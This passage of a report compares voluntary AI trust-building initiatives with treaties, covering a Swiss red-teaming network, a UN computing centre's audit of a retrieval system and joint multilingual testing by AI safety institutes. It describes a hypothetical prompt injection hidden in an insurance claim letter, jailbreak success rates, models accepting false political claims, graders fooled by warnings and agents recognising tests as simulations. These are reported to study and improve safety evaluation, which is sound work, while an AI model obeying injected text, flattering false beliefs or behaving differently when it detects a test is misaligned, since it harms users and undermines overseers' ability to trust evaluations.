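# Trust-building initiatives on AI risk: what academia, industry and diplomacy have produced together, compared with treaties

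## What is a trust-building initiative, and how does it differ from a treaty?

Trust-building initiatives on AI risk are voluntary arrangements through which governments, companies and researchers try to make AI development safer and more predictable. They have multiplied since 2023. Some are networks of government bodies that test AI models. Others are scientific reports that many countries back jointly, pledges that companies make at summits, or schemes under which developers report on how they manage risk. Switzerland launched one of them, the Call for Trust and Transparency, in Davos in January 2024. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, by contrast creates legal duties for the states that join it.

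Most of these efforts concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies build nearly all of these models, so an arrangement among governments alone leaves out the people who know them best.

### The main terms

A multi-stakeholder initiative is a standing arrangement in which governments, companies, universities or civil society groups work together without being bound by a treaty. The documents they produce are usually soft law, meaning written commitments without legal force, such as declarations, pledges and codes of conduct.

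An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or investigates its incidents. Much of this testing is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the weakness. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Track 2 dialogues are informal talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who attend in a private capacity.

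A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that have ratified it, once it has entered into force. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document counts as a treaty only if the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the agreement, and it is in writing. Companies have no such power, so AI developers cannot join a treaty. A treaty normally affects them only through the national laws that its members pass.

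A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations.

### How a treaty comes into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 United Nations treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. States first negotiate a text, then adopt it, either with the consent of every state that took part or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote.

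States then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process but does not yet bind it to the treaty. Signing obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the later, formal act by which the state accepts the treaty as binding. The time between signature and ratification allows the government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs.

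Even after states ratify a treaty, it enters into force only once its own conditions are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular states. The Vienna Convention dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. A state can also join a treaty while opting out of some of its provisions by making a reservation, as long as the treaty allows it and the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

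Monitoring is the last stage, and it varies by treaty. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check what members do with nuclear material. Under other treaties, members monitor one another or report on themselves.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Comparing these instruments requires finer distinctions than "binding" and "voluntary". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a commitment is legally binding, so that a breach opens the way to legal claims and remedies. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently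 of the others.

A summit declaration usually ranks low on all three. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, for example, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses. Nobody could sue over that, and it would be hard to say what would count as a breach. Declarations can be more exact. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise.

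A company pledge also creates little obligation, at least in international law, but its drafters decide how precise it is. "We will release models responsibly" commits a developer to almost nothing, while "We will not release a model that fails this test until an outside evaluator confirms the fix" is a rule that an outsider could hold the developer to. The second pledge also delegates to the evaluator the decision about whether the problem is fixed. Most of the danger comes from vague pledges. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak, the actors a loose norm is meant to govern are usually the ones who interpret it.

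A ratified treaty is high on obligation, but it can be high or low on precision and delegation. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is binding and precise but delegated little authority, while the 1985 ozone convention was binding but mostly general. Obligation can also be conditional. Most arms control agreements let a member withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

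A precise pledge may constrain a developer more than a vague treaty constrains a state. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that more law is better, and they leave compliance out of their definition so that one can still ask whether law increases compliance. They treat it as an empirical question whether legal force changes behaviour without a strong court to enforce it. They add that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that states think legal force matters.

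### Why rivals would share safety information

A company that tells a competitor about a flaw in its model gives away information, and so does a government that shows a rival how it tests for dangerous capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) collects reasons from history why states have talked to their rivals despite this risk.

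Some risks require cooperation because they cross borders or because restraint works only if everyone shows it. The leader in a technology can also gain by sharing part of it. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation, because an accidental Soviet explosion would have been a problem for the United States too. Rivals also exchange information to avoid frightening each other. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and the observed country may inspect the plane first. Countries also cooperate on projects that cost too much for one of them alone, such as the International Space Station.

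The nuclear lock could be given away because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The main question is whether AI safety research can be separated from sensitive work in the same way. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) are fairly optimistic in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They treat performance and safety as separate lines of research, so parties can cooperate on safety while keeping performance gains to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, a standard safety technique, also made models more useful. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons contain information that no government wants to leak, and a hostile partner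 could hide a back door in joint software.

Both can be right, since the answer depends on the material. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and research into verification are among the safer things to work on together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that the United States might not need international cooperation if export controls on chips and very strong security around its models preserved its lead, though that would not help countries without a lead.

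### Trust, transparency and verification

Trust is relying on another party while accepting that it might let you down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, it involves relying on both the other party's competence and its willingness to act. Monitoring the other party can reduce the risk of being let down, but past a certain point, more monitoring may mean less trust. By this definition, much of the "trust-building" on AI creates grounds for relying on a party without trusting it. Such grounds are probably more useful than trust to a government facing a rival.

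Transparency lets outsiders see information, such as a developer's published test results, but they may still be unable to tell whether the results are complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details are legitimately secret and others mean little to non-experts.

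Verification is being able to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define it as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. States care about this because one-sided restraint can leave the restrained party worse off. For companies, Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts get secure access to non-public material, including internal records and interviews with staff. (Several of the authors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the proposal.)

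Neither kind of checking is mature. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest level. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. For international verification, Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers. Some are built into AI chips, some use devices attached to the chips, and some rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The hardware layers need much more engineering work, and until then a cheater could probably get around them.

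### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or a shared test, that lowers the chance of conflict or accident by making parties more predictable to one another. Parties can take such steps even when trust is low and verification is immature. The practice became popular in the Cold War, when states invited rivals to observe military exercises that might otherwise have looked like preparations for an attack. Participants at the 2023 workshop settled on seven measures suited to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

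| Measure | What it should prevent | A weakness the proceedings record |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Escalation when nobody knows whether a person or an AI system caused an incident | China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary during the balloon crisis of February 2023 |
| Incident sharing | Repeats of accidents and near misses | No agreement on what counts as an incident, or on why anyone would report one |
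| Model and system cards (documents on a model's uses, limits and test results) | Misjudging what a system can do | Outsiders struggle to verify them, and adversaries may exaggerate or under-report |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Mistaking fabricated media for real events in a crisis | Bad actors can remove or fake watermarks |
| Collaborative red teaming | Surprise at dangerous capabilities, and poor preparation for emergencies | Export rules on weapons-related information complicate the testing |
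| Table-top exercises (simulated crises) | Misreading each other's intentions and emergency procedures | Hard to organise when trust is low |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Gaps between developers in how reliably their models refuse dangerous requests | Refusals cover only the dangers that people already know about |

Shoker and colleagues argue for such measures partly because they require fewer parties to negotiate, put less of a reluctant state's credibility at risk, and can start small and become formal rules later. They are also easier to change or drop than a treaty, which helps while the technology is moving fast but also makes it easier for a party to abandon a promise that becomes inconvenient. The listed measures are proposals, supported largely by military and industrial precedent, and the refused phone call shows that a channel can exist and go unused when it matters.

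### Output, outcome and impact

Judging a trust-building initiative requires distinguishing its output, outcome and impact. The output is what the initiative publishes or builds, the outcome is what participants then do differently, and the impact is the harm the world avoids as a result.

A hypothetical developer, Larch, signs a pledge at a summit to let a safety institute test every new model for the ability to break into hospital networks. The institute tests the next model, finds that it can break into these networks, and publishes a summary. Larch delays the release by two months and adds safeguards. Over the following year, no hospital suffers an attack that uses the model.

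The pledge is an output that anyone can read. The summary is also an output, but readers have to take it partly on trust because Larch may have influenced the scope of the test or what was published. The delay looks like an outcome, but confirming that requires knowing what Larch would have done without the test. It might have delayed anyway because it was short of chips or because its own engineers had already found the flaw. Larch would have an incentive to credit the pledge either way. Comparing Larch with developers that never signed would help only a little, because companies may sign pledges to do what they already intended.

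The avoided attack is the hardest part to show, because it did not happen. Perhaps nobody was planning one, or perhaps the attackers used a competitor's model. Baker and colleagues raise a related problem for verification, that even solid proof that a model scores below a limit on a test does not show whether that limit addresses the danger.

These uncertainties compound quickly. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an observer is 90 per cent confident that the summary is faithful, 50 per cent confident that, if so, the finding caused the delay, and 20 per cent confident that, given both, the delay and the safeguards stopped an attack. The observer's confidence in the whole chain is then only 9 per cent, even though nobody doubts that the pledge exists. A 9 per cent chance of having spared a hospital might still justify the test, but claiming that chance is very different from saying "Larch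 signed, and no hospital was attacked".

Treaties can be judged on the same scale. A ratification is an output, like a signature on a pledge, and a treaty with a hundred members may not have changed what any of them do. Some treaties provide better evidence of outcomes because inspectors can record what members did, but inspection does not show what would have happened without the treaty.

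## What did Switzerland's Call for Trust and Transparency set up, and what came of it?

Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) launched the Call for Trust and Transparency with the AI Center of the university ETH Zurich in January 2024, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In *How Switzerland can take the lead in responsible AI development*, Zwinggi (2024), a managing director of the Forum, wrote that the initiative aimed to bring academics, policymakers and companies together to find quick, practical solutions to AI risks. He wrote that it would focus on tangible action rather than rhetoric.

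The first action was a red-teaming network. The programme of AI House Davos, a venue whose partners included the ETH AI Center, lists the network's launch for 16 January. The speakers included Alexandre Fasel, the ministry's state secretary, and executives from Microsoft and Zurich Insurance Group. Microsoft (2024) reposted the organisers' announcement two days later.

### The plan for the network

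The organisers initially complained that companies were each testing their own language models without pooling the results, and that users could not always tell whether anyone had tested a system. The organisers were concerned about biased or inaccurate output, abuse such as writing custom malware, copyright violations, and harmful advice.

Members were to start by sharing scenarios and threat models with the researchers. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they might get it. In a hypothetical case, an insurer might worry that a customer will hide the sentence "approve this payment" in a claim letter, hoping that the language model that reads the letters will obey it. The researchers would then try such attacks on models to see whether they work. Florian Tramèr, who runs a lab on secure and private AI at ETH, shared the academic lead with Carmela Troncoso,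 a security and privacy researcher at EPFL, the other federal institute. Alexander Ilic, the executive director of the ETH AI Center, oversaw coordination.

If the trick worked, the members would hear about it before the researchers told the public, so the insurer and any other member with a similar system would have time to change it. All results would go into a database of attacks and ways to prevent them. The organisers hoped the work would also help regulators develop standard tests.

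Telling members first makes sense because an attack that becomes public before anyone has a fix mostly helps attackers. Security researchers often give software companies a head start for the same reason. Although the organisers called the network "fully transparent", their plan was vaguest about what outsiders would see and when. The members' head start should be limited, but the organisers announced no deadline for publication. They also didn't say who would decide that a result was ready to publish, what would happen if a member refused to fix a flaw, or whether outsiders would have access to the database.

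### Who joined

Twelve organisations had committed to take part by mid-January 2024:

- Cohere and Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that trained language models
- Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models
- Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Amazon's cloud business, AWS
- Swisscom, a telecoms company
- the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit
- Zurich Insurance Group, Roche and the Global Fund

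The organisers introduced them as "12 major tech companies", but some of them are not tech companies. Zurich sells insurance, Roche makes drugs, and the Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Including them probably helped, because organisations that use AI on patients' or customers' data know about failures that a model's developer may never see.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on the list, so the network had no commitment from four of the leading developers of frontier models. Several members did train their own language models, and Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's. Researchers can also attack any publicly available model, with or without its developer's consent. But only the developer can let them test a model before release or promise to fix what they find. The network was therefore better placed to study how organisations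 use AI than the most dangerous capabilities of the newest models.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI had joined, though the AI House programme for the day of the launch lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Anna Makanju, then a vice-president of OpenAI, as speakers on other panels. The organisers did not say in their announcement why the two companies had not joined or whether they had been asked to.

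### What the network has published

The network's only known public output is its launch announcement, which lists its members. Web and news searches found nothing it has issued since, such as a report or database, and no mention of new members or a closing date. The searches did not cover the academic papers of the network's two leads.

The network may still have done work that is not publicly credited to it. Members were supposed to see the results first, and a company that quietly fixed a flaw has little reason to advertise it. Some of the work may also have appeared in academic papers that do not mention the network. Tramèr and Troncoso have stayed in the field and lead the work on security, red teaming and privacy at the Swiss AI Initiative, a separate research programme of ETH and EPFL.

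The plan had a private half and a public half. If the network had followed the whole plan, it would very probably have published at least one result in the 33 months to October 2026. The lack of published results is therefore strong evidence that the public half was not carried out. It does not show whether the network worked only in private or stopped after a few meetings, because the public record would look the same in either case.

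Two later documents make it slightly more likely that the Call is dormant. About a year after the launch, ETH's president wrote the World Economic Forum's *These 3 GenAI examples show the power of science diplomacy*, an article on Swiss science diplomacy. It describes joint work on testing AI models, on supplies for the Red Cross and on UN peacekeeping, and mentions ETH's membership of an AI alliance led by IBM, but not the Call, which ETH co-founded. The FDFA's *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2025*, the Swiss government's report on its foreign policy in 2025, also omits the Call from its section on digital governance, which covers many other Swiss initiatives, including the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. An official with results to show would probably have mentioned them in one of these documents.

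The ministry has also reorganised its digital work, which used to have its own division. By September 2025, this work had moved to a new Digital and New Tech Policy Section within a broader division for prosperity and sustainability (FDFA, 2025). The ministry said it made the change because digital policy cuts across other subjects. The new section deals with digital governance, the regulation of new technologies, cross-border data and cybersecurity. Its task description does not include red teaming or the Call.

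The reorganisation's effect on the Call is unknown. The Call's absence from the description does not show that it lost its institutional home, because the description also leaves out the International Computation and AI Network, a sister project that is still active.

### The International Computation and AI Network

The ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) on 17 January 2024, a day after the red-teaming network and in the same building. The Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, names seven founding members, citing ETH:

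- the FDFA
- ETH Zurich
- EPFL
- the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which belongs to ETH
- CSC, Finland's IT centre for science
- the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of AI researchers
- Data Science Africa, which trains and connects data scientists across the continent

No company is among them.

ICAIN's main purpose is access to AI rather than safety. Many countries lack the computing power and expertise to run AI projects, and the founders want to share theirs. According to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), ICAIN can draw on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Fasel warned in that article that without such help the digital divide would widen and inequality would grow. The founders also want to support transparent, open-source projects, so that anyone can see what data a model learned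 from.

The first projects were modest. In February 2024 the ministry reported three pilots with Data Science Africa to help farmers cope with climate change, and planned another on the quality of weather data. ICAIN was still working out how to choose projects and how to govern itself. In its report on 2025, the FDFA says that a pilot on climate and agriculture in Kenya and several humanitarian projects with the Red Cross started that year, but it gives no results for any of them.

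ICAIN has also been slow, but unlike the red-teaming network, it has left a public record of its work. One likely reason is that contributing is less risky for its members. Supercomputing centres routinely lend out computing time, whereas a company that shares a threat model exposes its weak points, sometimes to competitors. ICAIN's founders are also mostly public research bodies, which have good reason to publish.

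### The 2026 audit by EPFL and the UN computing centre

ICAIN's clearest contribution to AI safety came in July 2026. It brought together EPFL and the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides digital services to the UN system, for a red-teaming project. Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that UNICC was preparing to release to the public and reported the results in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*.

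The system answers questions about World Bank documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write the answer. ETH, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built the model, Apertus, which the World Economic Forum (2026) describes as Switzerland's first large open-source language model, with public weights, training data and methods.

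Dandapani and colleagues tested the whole system rather than Apertus alone, because Apertus's developers leave much of the protection against misuse to whoever deploys the model, and because the search step can introduce new errors. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a copy in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, replaced Apertus.

The team looked for four kinds of failure. The first was jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce material that its safety training should block, such as malware or disinformation. They tested for this with 733 prompts from three public collections. The second was answering questions whose answers are not in the documents, when the system should decline.

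| Test | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, HarmBench (320 prompts), official judge | 2.19% | 0.00% |
| Successful jailbreaks, HarmBench, second judge | 12.81% | 0.31% |
| Successful jailbreaks, JailbreakBench (100 prompts) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Successful jailbreaks, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | 5.43% | 1.92% |
| Declined or asked for clarification, on-topic but unanswerable (496 prompts) | 22.58% | 72.18% |
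| Declined or asked for clarification, off-topic trivia (200 prompts) | 35.00% | 86.50% |

The two HarmBench rows come from the same answers and differ only in the judge, an AI model that decides whether each answer is harmful. Dandapani and colleagues use the lower figure in their abstract, but the higher one is probably closer to the truth. The official judge failed on 47.5 per cent of the Apertus answers because they were too long. It flagged seven of the 320 answers, or 2.19 per cent, so that figure seems to count as safe every answer the judge could not process. Excluding those answers would give about 4.2 per cent. The second judge could process all the answers and found a much wider gap between the two systems.

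GPT-5 returned an empty answer to between 11 and 29 per cent of the prompts, depending on the collection. On StrongREJECT the judge counted these as refusals, which the authors note makes GPT-5 look better at refusing than it is. Apertus always gave an answer or an explicit refusal. The authors read the seven flagged answers themselves and judged only two to be clear jailbreaks. In both, Apertus had begun to write political misinformation about real people.

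The results on unanswerable questions are worse. The team wrote the on-topic questions by altering claims from World Bank documents and asking about the altered versions, then checked that the collection did not contain the answers. The Apertus system still answered more than three quarters of these questions. It also answered 130 of the 200 trivia questions, although it is meant to answer only from World Bank documents. Answering a trivia question is harmless in itself, but it shows that the system often fails to detect when its answers go beyond its sources.

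The third kind of failure was hallucination, meaning statements that the retrieved passages do not support. Apertus's answers were about as close to the correct ones in general meaning as GPT-5's, but 15 to 27 percentage points less accurate on the facts. The main cause was misattribution. For example, a system might quote a real loan amount but assign it to the wrong country. Such errors are particularly bad for a public institution because the answer looks right to anyone who does not open the document.

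The last test measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe. The researchers wrote questions that began with a false and politically loaded claim ("Given that ..."), in left-leaning and right-leaning versions, and checked whether the system corrected it. The Apertus system accepted the false claim 92.7 per cent of the time. Some of these errors could come from missing knowledge, so the researchers also looked only at cases in which the system answered correctly when the claim was true. It still accepted the false version in 53 per cent of them.

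They found no significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning claims, but this is weak evidence of neutrality because a system that accepts nearly everything cannot favour one side by much.

#### How much the audit counts for

Dandapani and colleagues call their evaluation independent, but neither UNICC nor EPFL is a third-party evaluator in the usual sense. UNICC was testing its own system. EPFL helped to build the model, Apertus, and Martin Jaggi, one of the authors, sits on the steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, which developed it. However, the results are unflattering to both organisations. The authors report that Apertus accepts nine out of ten false claims, which suggests they were not trying to protect it. They also published their code, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

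EPFL's (2026) announcement was less frank than the paper. It presented the audit as a practical framework that other public bodies could adapt, and included none of the figures above. It is also unclear what UNICC did with the findings. The team rightly did the audit before the system's public release, and the paper recommends ways to fix the weaknesses. But neither the paper nor the announcement reports an outcome, such as a changed system or a delayed release.

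The audit nevertheless comes close to what the Call's organisers promised in 2024. An organisation explained how its system should behave, university researchers attacked it, and the public got the results and suggested fixes. The paper credits ICAIN with making the collaboration possible but does not mention the Call.

The audit was a much easier case than the one the Call was meant to address, because Apertus is open, the World Bank documents are public, and neither partner had a product to sell. It shows that a willing public institution can publish unfavorable findings about its own system, but not that Microsoft or Roche would do the same.

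### COMPL-AI and the Digital Trust Label

Two other Swiss projects address parts of the problem that the Call's organisers described. COMPL-AI deals with the lack of standard tests. Researchers from ETH and EPFL developed it with INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, and LatticeFlow AI, a company that grew out of ETH. They translated the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, into measurable criteria and tested how well existing models met them. ETH's president, in his World Economic Forum article, called the result the first comprehensive technical interpretation of the Act.

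Such a translation is useful because a law may require a system to be robust without stating how many failures in a thousand are too many, and engineers need a number. But here researchers and a company chose that number, rather than a regulator or a court, so a model that passes their tests meets their reading of the law, which a court may not share. LatticeFlow also has a commercial interest, since it sells help with assessing AI systems. Even so, COMPL-AI gave regulators something concrete to adopt or reject, and the red-teaming network has not publicly offered them anything comparable.

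The Digital Trust Label is for users who cannot tell whether a digital service deserves their trust. It comes from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a Geneva foundation that grew out of a 2019 summit on digital ethics and started work at Davos in 2020. Companies can use the label to show that they are open about how a service works, much as a food label lists ingredients. It covers digital services in general, but the foundation has since promoted it as an answer to confusion about generative AI. The foundation's *The Era of Generative AI* argues that the growing number of AI rules and pledges has left companies uncertain and customers mostly uninformed.

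A label for the public has to be simple. It can show customers that a company discloses how it uses data, but it cannot easily convey that a system resists most jailbreaks and yet accepts false claims about politics. The foundation did have one advantage over the Call, in that it attracted more powerful participants. Executives from Google, Facebook and Huawei joined Microsoft and IBM at the 2019 summit, where participants accepted a statement of ethical principles. The Call asked companies to share threat models, which is harder than agreeing to principles, and in January 2024 only Microsoft and IBM among those five were on the list of companies willing to do so.

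## What has joint testing across countries and sectors found?

Governments have found it easier to test models together than companies have to share their weak points, partly because governments mostly picked models that anyone can download. In November 2024, government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network had published three joint tests by July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced each member's part in these tests and found no later joint test.

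Joint tests have revealed more about testing than about the safety of any particular model. Competent teams got different scores for the same model, and automated graders often disagreed with human ones. There is no public record of any developer changing a model because of these tests.

### How a joint test works

One or more institutes lead each test. They choose the risks and models and collect tasks, mostly from public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Other members comment on the plan and sometimes add tasks. Members then translate the tasks into their experts' native languages, often by correcting a machine translation.

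A lead institute runs the tests, and a few members rerun parts of them to check whether the results hold on a different technical set-up. In the multilingual tests, a language model graded the answers. Members' human graders also assessed the answers in their languages, and the published safety figures are based on the human grades.

When scores differ, members compare settings, share code and read the logs to see whether the cause was the model's behavior or the way they ran the test.

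### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran the first joint test before its opening meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose familiar benchmarks, some probably too easy for current models, because they wanted to practise testing together.

Singapore initially found that Llama answered 89.9 per cent of school maths problems correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent in the UK's test and 96.4 per cent in the US's. All three had used the same general method, and Singapore and the US had given the model the same eight worked examples. After sharing their code, the teams found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and that their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. If Singapore had tested alone, the six-point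 shortfall would have seemed to reflect Llama's ability.

The gap in scores on a reading test was harder to remove because no team had made a mistake. The US team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's at 77.5 and the UK's at 73.3. The US team had spent more time refining its instructions and had told the model to reason step by step. Whether that is too much help depends on the purpose of the test. A government worried about what a skilled attacker could get out of a model should give the model as much help as possible, while one interested in what ordinary users get should not.

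The US also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the second test, published in outline in February 2025, which checked whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

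On average, human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

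The judge's grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. These disagreements are about as large as the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure. An institute that relied on the judge alone therefore could not have told whether a lower safety score in Japanese came from the model or from the judge's errors.

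Some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few graders. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that local law could make a prompt invalid. One prompt meant to test copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity, in which it ran Mistral Large 800 times on a public benchmark and 130,000 times on a French one. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives these counts but no success rates. It reports that agreeing on instructions and software in advance, a lesson from the pilot, saved time.

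### AI agents

The third test covered agents, systems in which a language model plans and uses tools to carry out a task. The network published it in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The testers dropped Cantonese and Malay from the list of languages and added Hindi. All the tools were simulated, so a misbehaving agent could not harm anyone. Some company tests in 2026 lacked this precaution.

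One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent, far below the rates for conversation in the previous test. Not all the failures were harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The low scores therefore reflect both unsafe behaviour and limited ability, so a more capable agent could score higher without being safer.

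The judges did worse too. One disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. Some agents also identified their setting as a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

The UK led the cybersecurity part, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office deliberately varied the test settings. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped, even though the pilot had given reason to expect that small changes would matter a lot. The choice of benchmark mattered most. This is probably because one of the two benchmarks was too hard for either model, which left little room for the settings to affect the results.

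Repeating the tests mattered more. For about half of the tasks on the easier benchmark, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The fraud and leakage figures come from a single run, so small differences between languages probably mean little.

Mistakes can also occur after the testing, when results are reported. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model F did not. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reverses the two models. Seah and colleagues' full report is probably right, since it repeats the finding several times and explains it. But the network did not name the models, so an outsider could not simply rerun the test to check.

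#### Who runs the models

The division of work also affects who can check the results. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the second test and wrote new fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. There is no such record for Canada either, so national wealth cannot fully explain who ran the models. Both countries may have preferred their roles, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did.

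In the agent test, the judging tools were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little say over the tools.

### The new name and the work of 2026

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The British government's announcement, DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology.

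American politics probably also influenced the change of name. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members had described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. By the time the network was renamed, the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, and the US had not taken part in the agent test. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation was meant to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A network for "measurement" is easier to reconcile with those aims than one for "safety". The British announcement does not mention this motive, so it remains an inference.

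The network's 2026 publications are about testing methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions that the network released in February. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report how uncertain their results are and make it possible for others to repeat the work. They had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

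The network then issued its first best-practice guidance around the time of its meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep useful logs. The American, British and Singaporean teams ran into these problems in the pilot. The joint tests will have had a real effect if evaluators follow the guidance, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

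### AILuminate

More than half of the English prompts in the ten-language test came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Buyers can understand AILuminate's grades without knowing anything about testing.

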